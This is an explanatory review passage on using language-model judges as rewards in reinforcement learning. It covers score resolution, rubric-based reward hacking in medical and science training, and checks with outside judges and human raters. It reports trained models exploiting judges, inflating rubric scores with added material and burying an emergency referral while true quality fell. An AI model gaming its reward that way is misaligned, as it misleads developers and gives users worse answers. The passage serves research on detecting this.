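Zhang and colleagues' results show a milder mismatch between how accurate a judge is and how well its scores work for training. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts, but models trained on the ratings were usually better.

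Part of the reason is that GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group. If a judge scores every response 0.2 too high, the group average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. The accuracy measure counts those scores as wrong, but the model learns what it would have learned from correct ones.

A true/false verdict can also be correct and uninformative. Suppose four responses deserve 9, 8, 7 and 3 out of 10 on a criterion, and anything from 7 up counts as meeting it:

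| Response deserves | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false verdict | true | true | true | false |
| Rating by a harsh judge | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The four ratings are better for training than the four verdicts because they put all six pairs in the right order, even though every rating is too low. The verdicts are all correct, but they leave three of the pairs tied.

This ability to separate responses, called *reward resolution*, explains only part of the results. With the smaller judge, ratings also reduced ties but usually didn't produce the better model. Separating two responses helps only if the judge ranks them correctly. Resolution also can't explain why giving the verdict before the explanation produced better models with this judge, because none of the three output formats consistently reduced ties.

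Finer scores didn't prevent exploitation either in the March 2026 study, where models learned to exploit the judges even though the reward was the probability-weighted mean score. A developer choosing a judge for training can measure how often it correctly ranks the model's responses to the same question, and can repeat the test as training changes the model.

### Rubric scores that rise while other ratings fall

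Several studies from 2026 measured what happens when the reward comes from a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The judges explained and judged every criterion, but a formula combined their verdicts into the overall score. Three judges from different companies then checked the results with the same rubrics.

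With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. The study also looked at the criteria that the weak judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

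Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In the rest, the judge credited something the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. On the medical questions, the panel compared the untrained model with the one trained by the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, so adding material usually raised the score.

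*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar split with one judge and two sets of criteria. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which measure whether the response makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One trained model placed an emergency referral more than 2,000 characters into its answer.

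The paper attributes the loss to the weighted sum, which lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others. Requiring whole groups of criteria to be met together raised the second score to 34.9, and having the judge give one rating for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Halving the length limit raised it only to 27.1. Changing how the criteria are combined therefore helped, but it recovered less than half of the loss. The result also depends on the subject, since the corresponding score for writing rose by 16 points.

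The third study, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compared scores from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 every 20 steps. On medical questions, Claude's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Constant harshness or leniency in either judge couldn't explain this difference, because it would move that judge's whole curve up or down without changing its shape. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors could have changed as the responses changed.

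One remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every response in a group, so that the model can't rely on any one criterion. On science questions, dropping about half raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, though the score still fell 16 points from its peak. *CARE* (2026) proposes updating the rubric during training when new forms of exploitation appear.

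Strange behaviour after training isn't always caused by the reward. Xie and colleagues report that a model trained on rubric scores got stuck in loops of self-correction in 48.1% of its responses on a mathematics test, and they attribute this to the reward. But by the same measure, the untrained model looped more often, in 56.8% of responses. Self-correction phrases did become much more frequent after training, rising from an average of 0.9 per response to 25.4.

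Language models provided the independent ratings in all three studies of medical and scientific rubrics, so none is direct evidence that people would like the trained models less. In a blind human comparison by Weng and colleagues, a majority of raters preferred the trained model's response in 50.7% of cases and the other response in 8.7%, but the sample was small and the raters weren't experts. The reward also included a separate overall score and code checks, which may have made it harder to exploit. The training covered writing and instruction following rather than medicine.

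### Testing with a judge outside the training

A model's reward can therefore rise even if its responses don't improve. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes a more general argument, using search systems as its example. Researchers first confirm that a judge's scores agree with people's for existing systems. Developers then build the judge's scores into new systems, which differ from those the researchers tested it on. A system's score now depends partly on how well it matches the judge's own preferences. In the extreme case, if the top 20 results of one search method are defined as the correct answers, that method gets a perfect score however bad it is.

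The article accepts that building a judge into a system often produces real improvements that human assessors confirm, but it argues that the same judge can't measure those improvements.

One way to check for bias from the training grader is to test with a different judge. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) trained a medical model with a small grader and had other models score the same outputs. The scores varied, but the improvement remained. The paper says this reduces the concern about bias but does not fully rule it out. That caution is justified because, in the March 2026 study, GPT-4.1 gave high scores to outputs that misled it even though it was not used in training.

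*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* objects that developers can also train on the scores of any second judge, or group of judges, and that judges from different companies learn from much of the same text. This is a good reason not to rely on a second judge permanently, but one can still be useful. Claude detected a decline that GPT-4o-mini's scores had hidden. If two judges disagree about whether a model has improved, at least one is wrong, but they may agree only because they share a mistake. A second judge also loses some independence each time a developer uses its scores to decide which version of a model to keep.

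Another response is to change the criteria between training and testing. *Health-SCORE* (2026) tests its models on rubrics written by people rather than on the rubric it uses for training. This can reveal that a model has learned to satisfy a checklist at the expense of other qualities, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It doesn't protect against mistakes that the judge makes regardless of the rubric.

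Human ratings avoid both problems if people rate the trained model's own responses. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses from the study's models for harmful behaviour without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's agreement with them (alpha 0.786) was close to their agreement with one another (0.807). The raters also wrote the paper, so outside raters might have agreed less. The judge tended to rate some types of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers use it to measure changes during training rather than absolute levels.

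Such a check can be small. A developer could show people 100 pairs of responses to new questions, each with one response from before training and one from after, in random order and without labels. If they prefer the trained model's response in 65 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the result shows an improvement. If they prefer it in only 35 while the reward has risen, the developer should go back to an earlier version and look for what the judge has been overrating.
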